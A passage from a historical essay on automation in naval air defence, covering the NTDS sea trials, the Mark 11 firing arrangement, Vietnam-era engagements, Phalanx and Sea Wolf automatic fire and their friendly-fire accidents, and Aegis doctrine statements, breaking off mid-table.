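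The test at sea began in October 1961 on the aircraft carrier *Oriskany* and the frigates *King* and *Mahan*. The Operational Test and Evaluation Force, which reports only to the Chief of Naval Operations, was to judge the system independently. But its commander, Rear Admiral William Irvin, had sponsored NTDS in Washington, and he chose a former member of the sponsor's office, Lieutenant Commander Chandler Swallow, to run the evaluation. Boslaugh, in *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System*, admits that this looks like a conflict of interest. He argues that the navy's leaders wanted to find and fix the system's faults, and the evaluators did report serious ones.

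The navy flew increasingly large attacks against the ships, with up to 20 groups of aircraft approaching at different heights and from different directions. The evaluators counted the aircraft that crews detected and tracked, the missile and gun engagements the crews simulated, and the fighters they guided into firing positions. They compared these figures with those of manual plotting teams in earlier exercises. Swallow reported that NTDS was about ten times as fast and accurate as the manual teams, and that no attack overwhelmed it unless the program failed.

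The programs failed at least once a day, sometimes three or four times. *Oriskany*'s program contained one wrong instruction in a section that seldom ran. When the instruction did run, it set the clock in one computer to zero, which stopped all three computers. This happened several times during massed attacks. Programmers ashore searched for weeks before they found the error.

Another fault corrupted the picture without stopping the computers. Each ship estimated its own position from its course and speed, and the error grew during the day. The tracks it sent to other ships appeared miles from the real aircraft. Operators on those ships saw a radar echo with no symbol and opened a new track, so the system sometimes held three tracks for one aircraft. A program using these tracks could have ranked one attacker three times and recommended three weapons for it. Univac's programmers hurriedly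 wrote a routine called gridlock, which used the ships' radar measurements of one another to correct the positions.

The equipment did much better than the programs. The computers ran for an average of 1,500 hours between failures, against a goal of 200. Rear Admiral Charles Bergen, who had taken over from Irvin, recommended provisional approval, but wrote that he would have had to reject NTDS if the equipment had performed as badly as the programs. Programmers sailed with the three ships to the western Pacific to continue fixing the programs, and the navy fully approved the system in March 1963.

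### Too quick for comfort

Several senior officers visited the ships during the test, and their hosts invited them to try the threat evaluation and weapon assignment program. Most were uneasy and said they were handing a machine their judgment and their freedom to decide. Swallow came to think that the speed bothered them most, because the recommendation was on the screen by the time they had taken a finger off the button. He suspected they would have been happier if the computer had appeared to think for a while.

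He kept reminding them that these were recommendations and not orders, and that they could always add information and have the computer try again. This answers the worry about formal authority, but it is less helpful to an officer who has a minute to act and no quick way to tell whether another weapon would be better.

It is much harder to establish whether officers usually followed the recommendations. Swallow wanted the computers to record events during the test, but the recording routine needed so much memory that he would have had to remove one of the tactical functions. The CICs were also too dark to film, so he had to reconstruct the actions of about 90 operators and seven computers from written notes, voice recordings and data link tapes.

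The scores measured crews and computers together, so they do not show how often officers accepted the recommended weapon or what happened when they refused it. Faster plotting and a shared picture could account for much of the improvement over the manual teams, even if nobody had used the recommendations.

The strength of the opposition is uncertain too. Boslaugh writes that 95 per cent of senior officers were adamantly opposed to NTDS when the test began. Graf's ratio of 20 to 1, from an earlier informal survey, also comes to about 95 per cent, so Boslaugh may be applying that survey to a later date and a more senior group. Graf confirms that some officers were still reluctant during the test.

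### Moving the firing key

The separate weapons direction system duplicated part of NTDS. Both took in data from the same search radars, and both needed people to enter tracks. The navy had accepted the duplication at first because it didn't want a failure in an unproven computer system to put its missiles out of action. In early 1960, before the service test, Stoutenburgh began examining whether NTDS could do the weapons direction system's job as well. This would save space, weight and crew, and a few seconds each time a ship passed a dangerous target to its weapons.

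He found that NTDS would have to take over five functions:

- predicting whether a missile from the ship could intercept the chosen target, and when and where;
- working through the engagement logic, which was complicated;
- monitoring the state of the missile system before and after firing;
- checking continuously for unsafe conditions and warning the crew about them;
- assessing the result of the engagement.

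Stoutenburgh and Svendsen gave the detailed work to Lieutenant Commander Joseph Randolph, who was stationed at Univac's plant in St Paul, Minnesota. The new arrangement would go first to frigates armed with Terrier, an anti-aircraft missile with a range of about 20 miles. Randolph spent several months visiting the firms that made Terrier's launchers, its fire-control computer and the existing weapons direction systems. He then described in writing everything the program had to do and specified two new pieces of equipment.

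A new fire control data converter let the digital NTDS computer and Terrier's analog fire-control computer exchange data in both directions. The earlier converter had sent target data only one way. NTDS sent the target's range, bearing and elevation, and the fire-control computer pointed its narrow radar beam there. Once the radar had found the target, the fire-control computer sent back a more precise target position, a predicted impact point for the missile, and a recommended time to fire.

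The other was a weapons control panel for the engagement controller, who would sit at an NTDS console. The panel made the firing key part of NTDS and let the controller choose the type of missile, load the launcher and fire. Lights showed when a missile was on the rail and when it was ready to fire.

In May 1960 Stoutenburgh took the plan to the board that decided what equipment new ships would carry. Two NTDS consoles, the panel and the converter would replace five consoles, six refrigerator-sized cabinets and the old converter. Each ship would save 7,000 pounds of equipment high above the waterline, 300 cubic feet of space and two battle stations. The board agreed, provided that the new program fitted into the existing computers. The navy named the arrangement Weapons Direction System Mark 11.

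The Bureau of Naval Weapons had always been responsible for this function and resented losing it to the Bureau of Ships. Boslaugh repeats a legend that one of its engineers filed for retirement when he learned where the firing key was going. Some of its officers demanded that Randolph promise in writing to resign his commission if the project failed, and he sent the letter.

Their doubts about memory were reasonable. Even with Svendsen's generous estimate, the computers were nearly full, and the programming centre wanted to include other features. Captain Robert Foreman, who was to command the first ship with Mark 11, the frigate *Wainwright*, settled the matter. He listed every function with its memory use, ranked them from essential to unnecessary, and asked the programmers to delete from the bottom until Randolph's program fitted. Many of the competing features helped crews direct fighters.

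*Wainwright* entered service in January 1966, and in three months of trials that summer her crew shot down six targets with Terrier missiles. Boslaugh does not say how many missiles they fired, so the trials show that Mark 11 worked but not how reliably.

### Who decided after the move

The new equipment changed how a ship prepared to fire far more than it changed who fired.

| Task | First NTDS ships | Ships with Mark 11 |
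|---|---|---|
| Rank threats and recommend a weapon | NTDS program | NTDS program |
| Predict the interception, check safety and assess the result | Separate weapons direction system | NTDS program |
| Calculate when to fire | Analog fire-control computer | Analog fire-control computer |
| Load and fire the missile | Engagement controller at a separate console | Engagement controller at an NTDS console |

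The engagement controller still had to act before a missile left the ship, so Mark 11 stayed within the limit that McNally and Svendsen had set in 1955. Higher command also kept authority over the rules of engagement. But the Bureau of Ships and its programmers gained control over most of the calculations that an officer relied on when deciding whether to fire.

The ships also lost a partial check on errors. Operators of the old weapons direction system had kept their own tracks of the most important targets, so a mistake by an NTDS operator did not necessarily reach both sets of consoles. With Mark 11, one program held the track, ranked the threat and reported whether a missile could reach it. Once locked on, the fire-control radar still measured the target separately, which could expose an error in position but not in identity.

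### The British alternative and the problem of manual tracking

The Royal Navy developed its own system, Action Data Automation, over the same period. Like NTDS, it used general-purpose, stored-program computers, which were built by the British firm Ferranti. It also had a special-purpose digital computer that detected and tracked targets automatically, work that the first NTDS ships left to people. McNally and Svendsen had asked for an experimental device of this kind, but they expected American sailors to keep entering tracks by hand until the technology improved.

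The two navies also had to agree on a data link so that their ships could exchange tracks. The British wanted to send 36-bit words one bit at a time, which they expected to be cheaper and to leave more room for correcting errors. The Americans sent 30 bits in parallel. In 1958 Lord Mountbatten, an Admiral of the Fleet and a signals specialist, watched an American test in San Diego that produced far too many errors, and he blamed the parallel method. That night Svendsen's team traced the excess errors to two badly tuned components. Britain and Canada eventually adopted the American format, which became the NATO standard Link 11.

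From the mid-1960s the US Navy kept a ship about 30 miles off the North Vietnamese coast to identify everything that flew over the Gulf of Tonkin. Boslaugh's *The Naval Tactical Data System in Combat* puts the area at about 50,000 square miles, with an average of 100 aircraft in it and sometimes more than 300. Crews tracking them by hand, with grease pencils and status boards, could not keep up. The cruiser *Chicago*, which had NTDS, did keep up in June 1966, and the navy then assigned only ships with the system to the station.

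Even these ships had limited capacity. Each of a frigate's six operators could keep about five tracks accurate for long periods, so the ship could handle about 30. Several ships and a radar aircraft shared the load over the data link. But when operators were busy updating the tracks of friendly aircraft, they had little time to look for hostile ones.

The navy's solution was a device that read aircraft's IFF replies and sent their positions straight to the computer. The frigate *Belknap* took it to the Gulf in late 1967, and her captain soon reported that it was "absolutely essential". The device reduced the work of tracking aircraft that gave the correct reply, but operators still had to find and identify those that gave none.

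Friendly forces sent in their flight plans up to 18 hours ahead, and the ship's crew tracked each strike to its target and back so that no enemy could slip in among the returning aircraft. If the crew could not match an aircraft to a known flight, they assumed it was hostile, but they normally sent a fighter to look at it. They did not treat silence as proof of an attack, and they fired missiles only if the aircraft posed a clear and immediate threat.

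### Decisions to fire off Vietnam

During the war, NTDS was used mostly to direct aircraft. Boslaugh estimates that more than 90 per cent of the interceptions did not involve combat. Controllers guided fighters to tankers or unidentified aircraft, and helicopters to downed pilots. Chief Larry Nowell, who served in *Mahan* and *Chicago*, controlled more than 1,500 interceptions. Over 100 of these involved combat, and they led to the destruction of 13 North Vietnamese aircraft.

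Ships rarely fired missiles, and none of the engagements in Boslaugh's account shows an officer following or rejecting a recommendation from the threat evaluation program. A ship could also do without the program temporarily, because software the navy issued in the mid-1960s let a crew remove one function from memory to make room for another. In Boslaugh's example, a crew with many aircraft to track in peacetime could unload threat evaluation, use the space for more tracks, and reload the program from tape if they needed it. He does not say that any crew did this, but the option suggests that the programmers considered tracking the more constant need.

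The best-documented decision to fire came on 19 July 1972 aboard the frigate *Biddle*. Lieutenant Ralph Muse was in charge in the combat information centre. One of the two fighters protecting the ship had left to escort a damaged aircraft, and the fleet's command centre had turned down Muse's request for replacements. He asked the ship's language specialists, who were listening to North Vietnamese radio, whether they had heard anything unusual. They told him to look at the area south of Hanoi. The weapons coordinator found two fast aircraft heading for the ship, and within seconds both missile radars were locked on to the leader.

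The aircraft were less than nine miles away when a warning signal showed that their fire-control radar had found *Biddle*. Muse called for the captain but had no time to wait for him or to ask the fleet for permission, so he ordered two missiles fired. The leading aircraft disappeared from radar and the other turned back. The crew reloaded in less than 30 seconds, and the captain reached the CIC at about the time they finished.

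About 15 minutes later, three more aircraft appeared seven miles out, flying very low at 500 knots, which put them about 50 seconds from the ship. The missile radars had trouble locking on to them, so the captain turned the ship sideways and ordered the guns to fire a barrage. One aircraft flew directly over the ship, but no bomb exploded.

NTDS gave Muse's team a picture they could act on quickly, and the missile system responded almost at once. But they learned where to look from intercepted radio traffic, and Muse had to judge for himself that the aircraft were hostile. His orders would normally have involved a call to the fleet. There was too little time for that, so the decision passed down to a lieutenant, without any change to the software.

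Boslaugh argues that the shared picture made senior commanders more willing to delegate, because they could watch and step in only when something seemed to be going wrong. This is plausible, but the same picture would also have let them interfere more often, and he does not measure what they did.

An engagement earlier in 1972 shows how a rule built into a weapon system could shape a decision before anyone reached for the firing key. The frigate *Sterett* was escorting three ships that had been shelling the North Vietnamese coast. Her crew had already fired at two attacking aircraft when they detected two small vessels approaching at high speed, and they locked a missile radar on to the nearer one. If a new target appeared to rise from a surface target, the Terrier fire-control system treated it as a missile and automatically switched the radar to it. The operators saw the radar shift from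 the vessel to something in the air that was coming towards them.

Specialists in another compartment reported a signal they identified as the homing radar of a Styx, a Soviet-built anti-ship missile. *Sterett*'s crew fired two Terriers, and the target and both Terriers disappeared. The crew believed they had made history by shooting down a missile with a missile. Analysts later concluded that anything *Sterett* hit in the air was probably not a Styx, mainly because they believed North Vietnam had no anti-ship missiles at the time. A person decided to fire, but by then the radar was already tracking an object that the system had treated as a missile.

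## Weapons that fire without an order: 1967 to 1996

On 21 October 1967 two Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* off Port Said with Styx missiles. CIMSEC's *The Impact of Insignificance*, an essay on the Israeli Navy, puts the dead at 47. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, fleets had until then organised their air defence against manned aircraft. A missile is smaller than an aircraft and has no pilot who might turn back under fire. Missile boats were also cheap enough for countries with small navies.

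The sinking probably did more to speed up the development of naval missile defences than to start it, although Michael Armstrong, an operations researcher at Brock University in Canada, says it forced navies to develop them. The US Navy had tested a short-range missile system for this purpose aboard the frigate *Bradley* in February 1967, eight months before the sinking, and British engineers had studied an early form of the Sea Wolf missile in the mid-1960s.

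*Eilat* had needed warning as well as better weapons. Steeljaw Scribe's *The Sinking of the INS EILAT* reports that Israeli intelligence intercepted several Egyptian messages beforehand, including one that permitted missile launches from outside the harbour. None of these warnings reached the ship. A weapon that could detect a missile and fire by itself could have fired without them, provided that someone had switched it on.

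### Phalanx, from detection to firing

The designers of NTDS had left firing to a person, but the Phalanx close-in weapon system, a gun the US Navy developed to shoot down missiles, could fire on its own. General Dynamics based it on the army's six-barrelled Vulcan gun, and in 1973 the navy installed a prototype aboard *King*, one of the three ships that had tested NTDS in 1961. Production began in 1978, after trials aboard the destroyer *Bigelow* in 1977.

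GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, a Defense Department fact sheet, lists what the mount does automatically, from search and threat evaluation to firing, kill assessment and ceasing fire. On an NTDS ship, several operators and separate computers shared this work. Phalanx has its own search radar, tracking radar and computer, and can work with only the ship's heading from the combat system.

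NavWeaps gives the distances at which each step happens. The times below assume a missile flying straight at the ship.

| Distance | What Phalanx does | Seconds to impact at 300 m/s | Seconds to impact at 600 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nautical miles | Search radar detects the target and the software opens a track | 62 | 31 |
| 5 nautical miles | Software confirms the threat and the tracking radar locks on | 31 | 15 |
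| About 2 nautical miles | Gun opens fire | 12 | 6 |
| 1,490 metres | Target comes within the shells' effective range | 5 | 2.5 |

While the gun fires, the tracking radar measures both the target and the outgoing stream of shells, and the computer moves the gun to bring the shells onto the target. No gunner could make these corrections by hand. The early version fired 3,000 rounds a minute and emptied its 990-round magazine in 20 seconds.

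These times largely explain why navies accepted automatic fire here after resisting it elsewhere. The slower missile takes about 18 seconds to fly from the lock-on distance to the point where the gun opens fire, and the faster one about nine. A person who needed ten seconds to confirm would use up more than half of the first interval and all of the second. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a US Navy article, also justifies automatic fire on the grounds that the weapon's automated responses are faster than human reactions.

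Phalanx can also use much cruder rules than a system that has to tell distant aircraft apart. It protects the ship that carries it, and at two miles almost anything approaching at missile speed is dangerous, regardless of intent. This reasoning fails if a friendly aircraft flies the way a missile does.

### Three tests and no question about identity

According to NavWeaps, the Phalanx software applies three tests to a track:

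- **Direction.** The target must be getting closer. The software discards anything that is moving away.
- **Ability to hit.** Given its heading and speed, the target must still be able to manoeuvre into the ship.
- **Speed.** The target must be flying between a minimum and a maximum speed.

NavWeaps is not an official source and contains mistakes. For example, it places the loss of *Eilat* in the Six-Day War, which was fought four months before the ship sank. Its sequence of steps agrees with the navy's own descriptions, but its account of the exact tests has weaker support.

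None of the tests checks a target's identity. Phalanx does not read IFF replies, so it treats a friendly jet with a working transponder the same as one without. It leaves out the two cues that the officers in Liebhaber and Feher's study weighed most, and relies on course, speed and range, which its radars can measure in a few seconds.

The crew has to supply the missing judgment in advance by deciding whether to load the gun, whether to leave it on standby, and which mode to use. They can also change the speed limits. In manual mode, the computer finds a threat and recommends firing, but the gun needs an operator's consent, given by firing it. In automatic mode, the computer fires as soon as the target meets the firing conditions. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a training text, describes a manual override that lets an operator disengage a target. This gives the crew a veto, but to use it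 they have to recognise the mistake within the seconds shown in the table.

Without operator intervention, Phalanx stops firing when the target vanishes from radar, or when the target's speed and course change abruptly as it breaks up. It then moves to the next threat, and can process up to six at a time. Mechanical stops and software keep it from shooting into its own ship, but do not prevent it from hitting neighbouring ships.

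A crew could use different modes for different weapons during the same attack. In 1988 the destroyer *Chandler* was escorting a convoy in the Persian Gulf when her crew believed that a Silkworm, a Chinese-built anti-ship missile, was approaching. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship* reports that her commander later said he had come within about a minute of firing a longer-range Standard missile. He had time to make that decision himself, but the crew had set Phalanx to fire automatically if the suspected Silkworm came close. Neither weapon fired.

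### Sea Wolf's automatic engagement

Britain chose a missile for the same job, Sea Wolf, which entered service in 1978 aboard the frigate *Broadsword*. Edwards, a Royal Navy engineer officer, describes the first version as a "totally automatic weapon system" in *Seawolf Sitrep*, an article in the service's engineering journal.

The ship's surveillance radar first forms a track. The radar has IFF equipment, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Weapons Systems* (1977), so the system can use identity from the start, unlike Phalanx. A computer then calculates how fast the target is closing and how far from the ship it will pass (its crossing distance). It ranks the targets and assigns the most important one to a tracker, a separate radar that follows a single target closely. *Broadsword* had two trackers, each paired with a six-missile launcher.

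After checking that an interception was possible, the computer fired two missiles. The tracker followed both missiles and the target at once and measured the angles between them. The computer used these angles to send commands that kept each missile on the line from the tracker to the target. A launcher held enough missiles for three salvos before sailors had to reload it by hand.

In trials, Sea Wolf could hit small targets. Marconi Radar History describes tests in early 1975 in which another ship, about 20 kilometres away, fired a 4.5-inch shell without telling the defenders when. Sea Wolf detected and destroyed the shell within seconds. But a shell is in some ways an easy target, because it follows a predictable curve, arrives alone and comes down from a height.

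Very low targets were harder to track because the radar could not reliably tell them apart from their reflections in the sea. The designers added a television camera for these attacks. A leading seaman in the operations room, the British equivalent of the CIC, kept a crosswire on the target by hand, and the system guided the missile to it. Against sea-skimming targets, the "totally automatic" weapon therefore needed a human operator and clear weather. In a trial in November 1983, the frigate *Brilliant* used this method to defeat an Exocet, a French-built anti-ship missile.

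### Brilliant and Glasgow, 12 May 1982

The Royal Navy first used Sea Wolf in combat in the war that followed Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982. It paired its two Sea Wolf frigates with destroyers that carried Sea Dart, a missile with a much longer range. The destroyer was to shoot at distant aircraft, and the frigate was to protect both ships at close range.

On 12 May two waves of Skyhawk jets attacked *Brilliant* and the destroyer *Glasgow*. The Gazette, Britain's official journal, records that *Brilliant* shot down two aircraft with Sea Wolf and that a third crashed trying to evade. A bomb from the second wave hit *Glasgow* and damaged her engines but did not explode.

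*Brilliant* had the same weapon for both waves. The Royal Naval Association's *12 May* attributes the difference to the pilots, whose tactics in the second wave prevented Sea Wolf from locking on. Pilots, unlike shells, can change course, alone or together. The weapon's logic is also less suited to defending a second ship. An aircraft bombing a destroyer some distance away may never head for the frigate, so the crossing distance that the computer calculates is a poor guide to the danger.

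### Broadsword and Coventry, 25 May 1982

On 25 May, *Broadsword* and the destroyer *Coventry* were patrolling north of Pebble Island to intercept aircraft heading for the British landing area. The pairing worked well for most of the day. *Broadsword*'s radar was better at detecting low-flying aircraft against land, and her crew sent the tracks to *Coventry* over a data link. *Coventry*'s Sea Darts shot down at least two attackers, according to the Royal Navy's *Anniversary of Black Tuesday* (2021).

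Late in the day, two pairs of Skyhawks came in very low. Burke's *25th May 1982* reconstructs the attack using the board of inquiry's report and the testimony of the crew and the Argentine pilots. The first pair turned towards *Broadsword*, and her Sea Wolf locked on. The two aircraft were flying so close together that the radar showed one contact. Then one pilot crossed in front of the other to widen the gap. The single contact became two, the tracker lost its lock, and the launcher swung back to its stowed position.

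The crew tried to direct the system to the two new targets but ran out of time. A bomb bounced off the sea, passed up through *Broadsword*'s stern and wrecked the nose of the ship's helicopter without exploding aboard.

The system had been tracking the two aircraft as one contact. When the contact turned out to be two, the system broke off the engagement instead of continuing against either aircraft. Project Cornfield's ICON I had the opposite fault, since it could never withdraw a fighter from a target, even a decoy. A gunner who saw one aircraft become two would probably have kept shooting at one of them. Burke suggests that the designers were thinking mostly of single missiles, which would seldom cause this problem.

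MercoPress (2001), a South Atlantic news agency, instead blames *Broadsword*'s trouble on a computer failure. A breakdown calls for more reliable equipment, whereas a computer that drops its target while running as programmed, as in Burke's account, needs different rules. Burke's account is more detailed and draws on better evidence. He also counts one bomb from each of the two aircraft, whereas MercoPress reports four bombs.

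The second pair attacked *Coventry* moments later, and *Broadsword*'s Sea Wolf locked on again. *Coventry*'s captain was turning his ship to keep the aircraft on her starboard side, and the turn took her across *Broadsword*'s line of fire. The tracker lost the aircraft behind the destroyer, and *Broadsword* could not have fired without risking hitting her. *Coventry*'s crew fired a Sea Dart after a brief radar lock, which Burke thinks was almost certainly on the island. Three bombs hit *Coventry*. She capsized within the hour, and nineteen men died.

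Holding fire was right once *Coventry* was in the way. The fault was in how the two ships had manoeuvred together before that. They shared tracks over the data link, but *Coventry*'s captain also needed to know, within seconds, where *Broadsword*'s missiles would have to fly.

Confidence in the missiles also led the crews to forgo another defence when they twice held off two approaching Sea Harrier fighters. The first time, the fighters were still too far away, and *Broadsword*'s team believed that Sea Wolf could deal with the raid. The second time, the fighters were seconds from firing, but both ships seemed to have missile locks, and the fighters would have been flying into the path of the missiles. Keeping them clear was reasonable given what the crews believed, but that belief depended on two locks that did not last.

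### New radars for an old assumption

The later improvements Edwards describes were mainly to the equipment. The Type 911 tracker had a second radar at about four times the frequency of the first, which makes the beam about a quarter as wide for an antenna of the same size, so it picks up far less of the sea's reflection. New frigates with this tracker could engage targets automatically from high angles down to the wavetops, and no longer needed the sailor with the crosswire. The older ships were to get a better surveillance radar and a thermal camera.

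The navy had chosen the new tracker in early 1982, before the war, but the campaign persuaded it that more ships needed Sea Wolf. A later study using tactical modelling showed how poorly hand-loaded launchers could protect a ship against a stream of attackers, and the navy chose a vertically launched version of Sea Wolf for its next frigates. Each tracker could still handle only one target at a time.

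None of these changes settles what the program should do when one contact becomes two. It is harder to establish whether programmers rewrote that part of the software after the war. The best-documented response to Sea Wolf's failures was to automate more of the engagement, including the low-level shots that people had been making by hand.

### When Phalanx hit its own side

When Sea Wolf failed in the Falklands, it did not fire. Phalanx had three accidents in seven years in which it fired when it should not have, and people played a different part in each.

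In October 1989 the amphibious ships *El Paso* and *Iwo Jima* were on a gunnery exercise off Virginia and North Carolina. Projectiles or fragments from *El Paso*'s Phalanx struck two men aboard *Iwo Jima*, killing her navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley. Later retellings usually say that the gun had hit a target drone and fired at it again as it fell. This would fit the published logic, because a damaged drone that is still in one piece and closing on the ship remains a valid target. If so, it was an automatic misfire in an exercise that people had set up with another ship in range. But the gun's operating mode and what made it fire are unconfirmed, and the navy at first spoke only of "unidentified objects" from the gun.

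Before dawn on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm at a group of ships that included the US battleship *Missouri*, the US frigate *Jarrett* and the British destroyer *Gloucester*. *Missouri*'s crew launched chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that gives a false radar echo. *Jarrett*'s Phalanx was in what Fandom's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* calls "automatic target-acquisition mode". It locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit *Missouri*, two to three miles away. Nobody was hurt. *Gloucester* shot down the Silkworm with Sea Dart, a feat *Sterett*'s crew believed they had achieved in 1972.

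This was an automatic misfire, and the published tests do not explain it. Chaff drifts with the wind, so it should have failed the test for speed, unless the crew had set the minimum very low or the radar had measured the cloud's motion wrongly. NavWeaps calls the event a malfunction without saying what malfunctioned. The crew had decided to put the gun in automatic with a friendly ship nearby, which was hard to avoid with a missile on the way. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that *Missouri*'s crew also switched their ship's four Phalanxes from standby to automatic, and none of those fired.

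On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for the ship's gunners during an exercise west of Hawaii. Both airmen ejected, and *Yugiri*'s crew rescued them. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reports that a Japanese official first suggested a mechanical problem. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that the Japanese investigation instead found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position. The investigation also faulted the captain for not catching the mistake.

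NavWeaps adds that the gun was in manual control and that its radar had locked on to the A-6 instead of the target. This makes the accident an operator error, although the gun was already pointing at the wrong object before the officer gave the order to fire. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots, or about 175 metres per second, and places the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it. At that speed, the officer would have had to wait only a little over half a minute for the target to reach the same point.

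The software's speed limits could not have prevented the error either. A towed target flies at the same speed as the aircraft pulling it, so any setting that let the crew practise on the target would also let the gun engage the aircraft. Only position or identity could distinguish the two, but the officer did not wait for the position, and Phalanx does not check identity.

This kind of mistake had also happened with older weapons. The NavWeaps page gives a first-hand account from the destroyer *Halsey Powell* in 1967, when her gun director locked on to a tow cable and began following it towards the towing aircraft. A shell cut the cable about halfway along.

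### What kept the harm small

These three accidents killed one person. The design deserves some of the credit, though less than a short list of its safeguards would suggest.

Phalanx engages only objects at short range, but its shells can land much farther away. NavWeaps lists an effective range of 1,490 metres for one common type and a maximum range of 5,500 metres. A ship can therefore be hit well beyond the gun's effective range, as *Missouri* was. The harm to *Missouri* was limited because only four rounds hit her and the shells carry no explosive.

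The criteria provide more protection because they rule out anything that is moving away, too slow or unable to reach the ship, which covers most of what flies past a warship. But they don't protect a friendly aircraft whose approach meets them, and the burst at the chaff shows that the gun can fire at something that should have failed them. Sea Wolf's requirement for a clean, continuous lock reduced the chance of a wild shot, but it also meant that *Broadsword* had no missile in the air during two attacks.

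Crews probably prevented the most accidents by keeping the gun out of automatic until they expected an attack. *Missouri*'s guns were on standby until a missile was coming. Waiting limits automatic fire to periods when an approaching object is much more likely to be hostile, but it also makes the defence depend on somebody noticing the threat in time. The Phalanx aboard the frigate *Stark* was on standby when two Exocets hit the ship in 1987. Manual mode is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because an officer can approve a shot without establishing what the gun is aiming at, as happened in *Yugiri*.

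These cases alone can't give an accident rate for automatic fire, because that would require knowing how many hours crews left their guns in automatic mode with friendly ships or aircraft nearby. Two of the three accidents happened in exercises, where sailors deliberately sent targets towards a loaded gun.

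## Aegis doctrine statements: engagement rules that crews can set, 1969 to 2026

In the late 1960s the US Navy began designing an air-defence system to meet a more severe threat from anti-ship missiles, and in 1969 it named the project Aegis. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) lists the system's parts as a phased-array radar, a command and display system, a weapon control system, launchers and missiles. The navy first deployed Aegis in 1983 on a new class of cruisers and later put it on destroyers. By 2018 more than 80 American warships carried it, according to Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None* (2018).

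On the first NTDS ships, sailors entered tracks by hand and programmers ashore wrote the rules for ranking threats. On Aegis ships, the radar opens and updates tracks automatically, and the crew can write rules for what the computers should do with them. A Phalanx crew can adjust the gun's speed limits, but an Aegis crew can also choose a rule's other conditions, its action, and whether a person has to approve that action.

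### One track, from the radar to the launcher

The Aegis radar, SPY, has flat antennas fixed to the ship's superstructure and steers its beams electronically, so it can send more pulses towards a possible target as soon as the first echo returns. It can then open a track without waiting for an antenna to come round again. In *Trust in the Machine* (2019), Montgomery, a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, writes that the radar can search, track targets and guide missiles at the same time, and can follow more than 100 targets, compared with about 30 for an NTDS frigate.

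The track goes to a computer called Command and Decision, which holds the object's position and motion, IFF reply, identity, and category (air, surface or underwater). Command and Decision compares these facts with every doctrine statement the crew has switched on. If a statement calls for an engagement, the track passes to the Weapon Control System, which works out whether and where an interceptor can meet the target. The Weapon Control System also manages the illuminators, radars that light up a target so that an interceptor can home on the reflection. A ship has only a few illuminators, so the system has to schedule their use.

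Command and Decision determines which targets to engage, and the Weapon Control System then calculates how to engage them. If a doctrine statement is badly written, Command and Decision can designate a friendly aircraft as a target, and a Weapon Control System that is working correctly will calculate an accurate shot at it.

The navy tested this chain more thoroughly than most combat systems. Young writes that the parts of other ships' systems were usually first brought together aboard the ship. The navy assembled almost all of Aegis at a site on land, where it simulated only the missiles and launchers, and then fired live missiles from a development model at sea. These trials could show that the computers applied a statement correctly, but not whether a statement a crew wrote years later was a good one.

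### What a doctrine statement contains

Operators enter doctrine statements at a console. Montgomery takes her list of possible conditions from a 1987 article by John Gersh in the *Naval Engineers Journal*:

- geometry, meaning range, bearing, altitude and map coordinates;
- motion, meaning course, speed, whether the track is inbound or outbound, and how close it will pass;
- the identity that the system currently gives the track;
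- the IFF reply;
- the category, which is air, surface or subsurface.

The conditions on range, bearing and coordinates define the area where the statement applies. The statement then gives an action and, if the action involves a weapon, an engagement mode.

The choice of area can itself cause trouble. A circle centered on the ship moves with it. At 20 knots a destroyer covers 20 nautical miles in an hour, so a circle of that radius may be clear of an airline route at noon and lie across it by one o'clock. If the crew defines the area by map coordinates instead, it stays fixed, but the ship can sail out of it.

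The condition on how close a track will pass needs a short calculation. If the track is at range *R* and its course points away from the ship by an angle θ, then, ignoring the ship's own movement,

closest distance = *R* × sin θ.

To pass within a 2-mile limit, a missile 20 nautical miles away must be on a course within 5.7 degrees of the ship. At 5 miles, its course can be up to 23.6 degrees off. A weaving missile can therefore fall outside the limit when it is far away and inside it later. A small error in the measured course also matters most at long range, when the crew would have the most time to correct a mistake.

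Gersh's list does not include an aircraft's origin or intelligence reports, the cues that ranked first and third with the officers in Liebhaber and Feher's study. A crew can use these cues only indirectly, by drawing the area around a suspect airfield or by changing the track's identity.

### Rules that label and rules that fire

Aegis doctrine statements control more than weapons. *Next Generation Combat Systems* (Schmid, Zitzman and colleagues, 2005), a presentation by engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes automated decisions about identification, engagement and radar control. A radar rule might concentrate the search in the direction the crew expects an attack from. An identification rule gives a track a label such as "assumed hostile". An engagement rule makes the system prepare or fire a weapon.

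Identification rules don't launch weapons, but an engagement rule can use a track's label as one of its conditions, so a change in how the system labels tracks can change what the ship shoots at. The label also doesn't show how strong the evidence was. An engagement rule that depends only on the label "assumed hostile" will treat a guess the same way as a confirmed identification.

The navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, lists several sources of identity: IFF, intelligence reports, receivers that pick up an aircraft's radar, operational orders, and how the aircraft responds when told to manoeuvre. Each manual must also include a table showing how long each source usually takes. Software can process an IFF reply almost at once, but asking an unknown aircraft to turn requires an operator, a clear radio channel and a pilot who is listening. The slower evidence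 can affect the decision only if somebody enters it before an engagement rule takes effect.

### Four modes and a key

Scharre visited the navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. He describes four settings for engagements.

| Setting | What the system does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supplies the track and carries out the operators' commands | Directs the engagement and fires |
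| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | Decides whether to fire, and fires |
| Auto SM | Carries out more of the engagement | Still has to act before a missile leaves |
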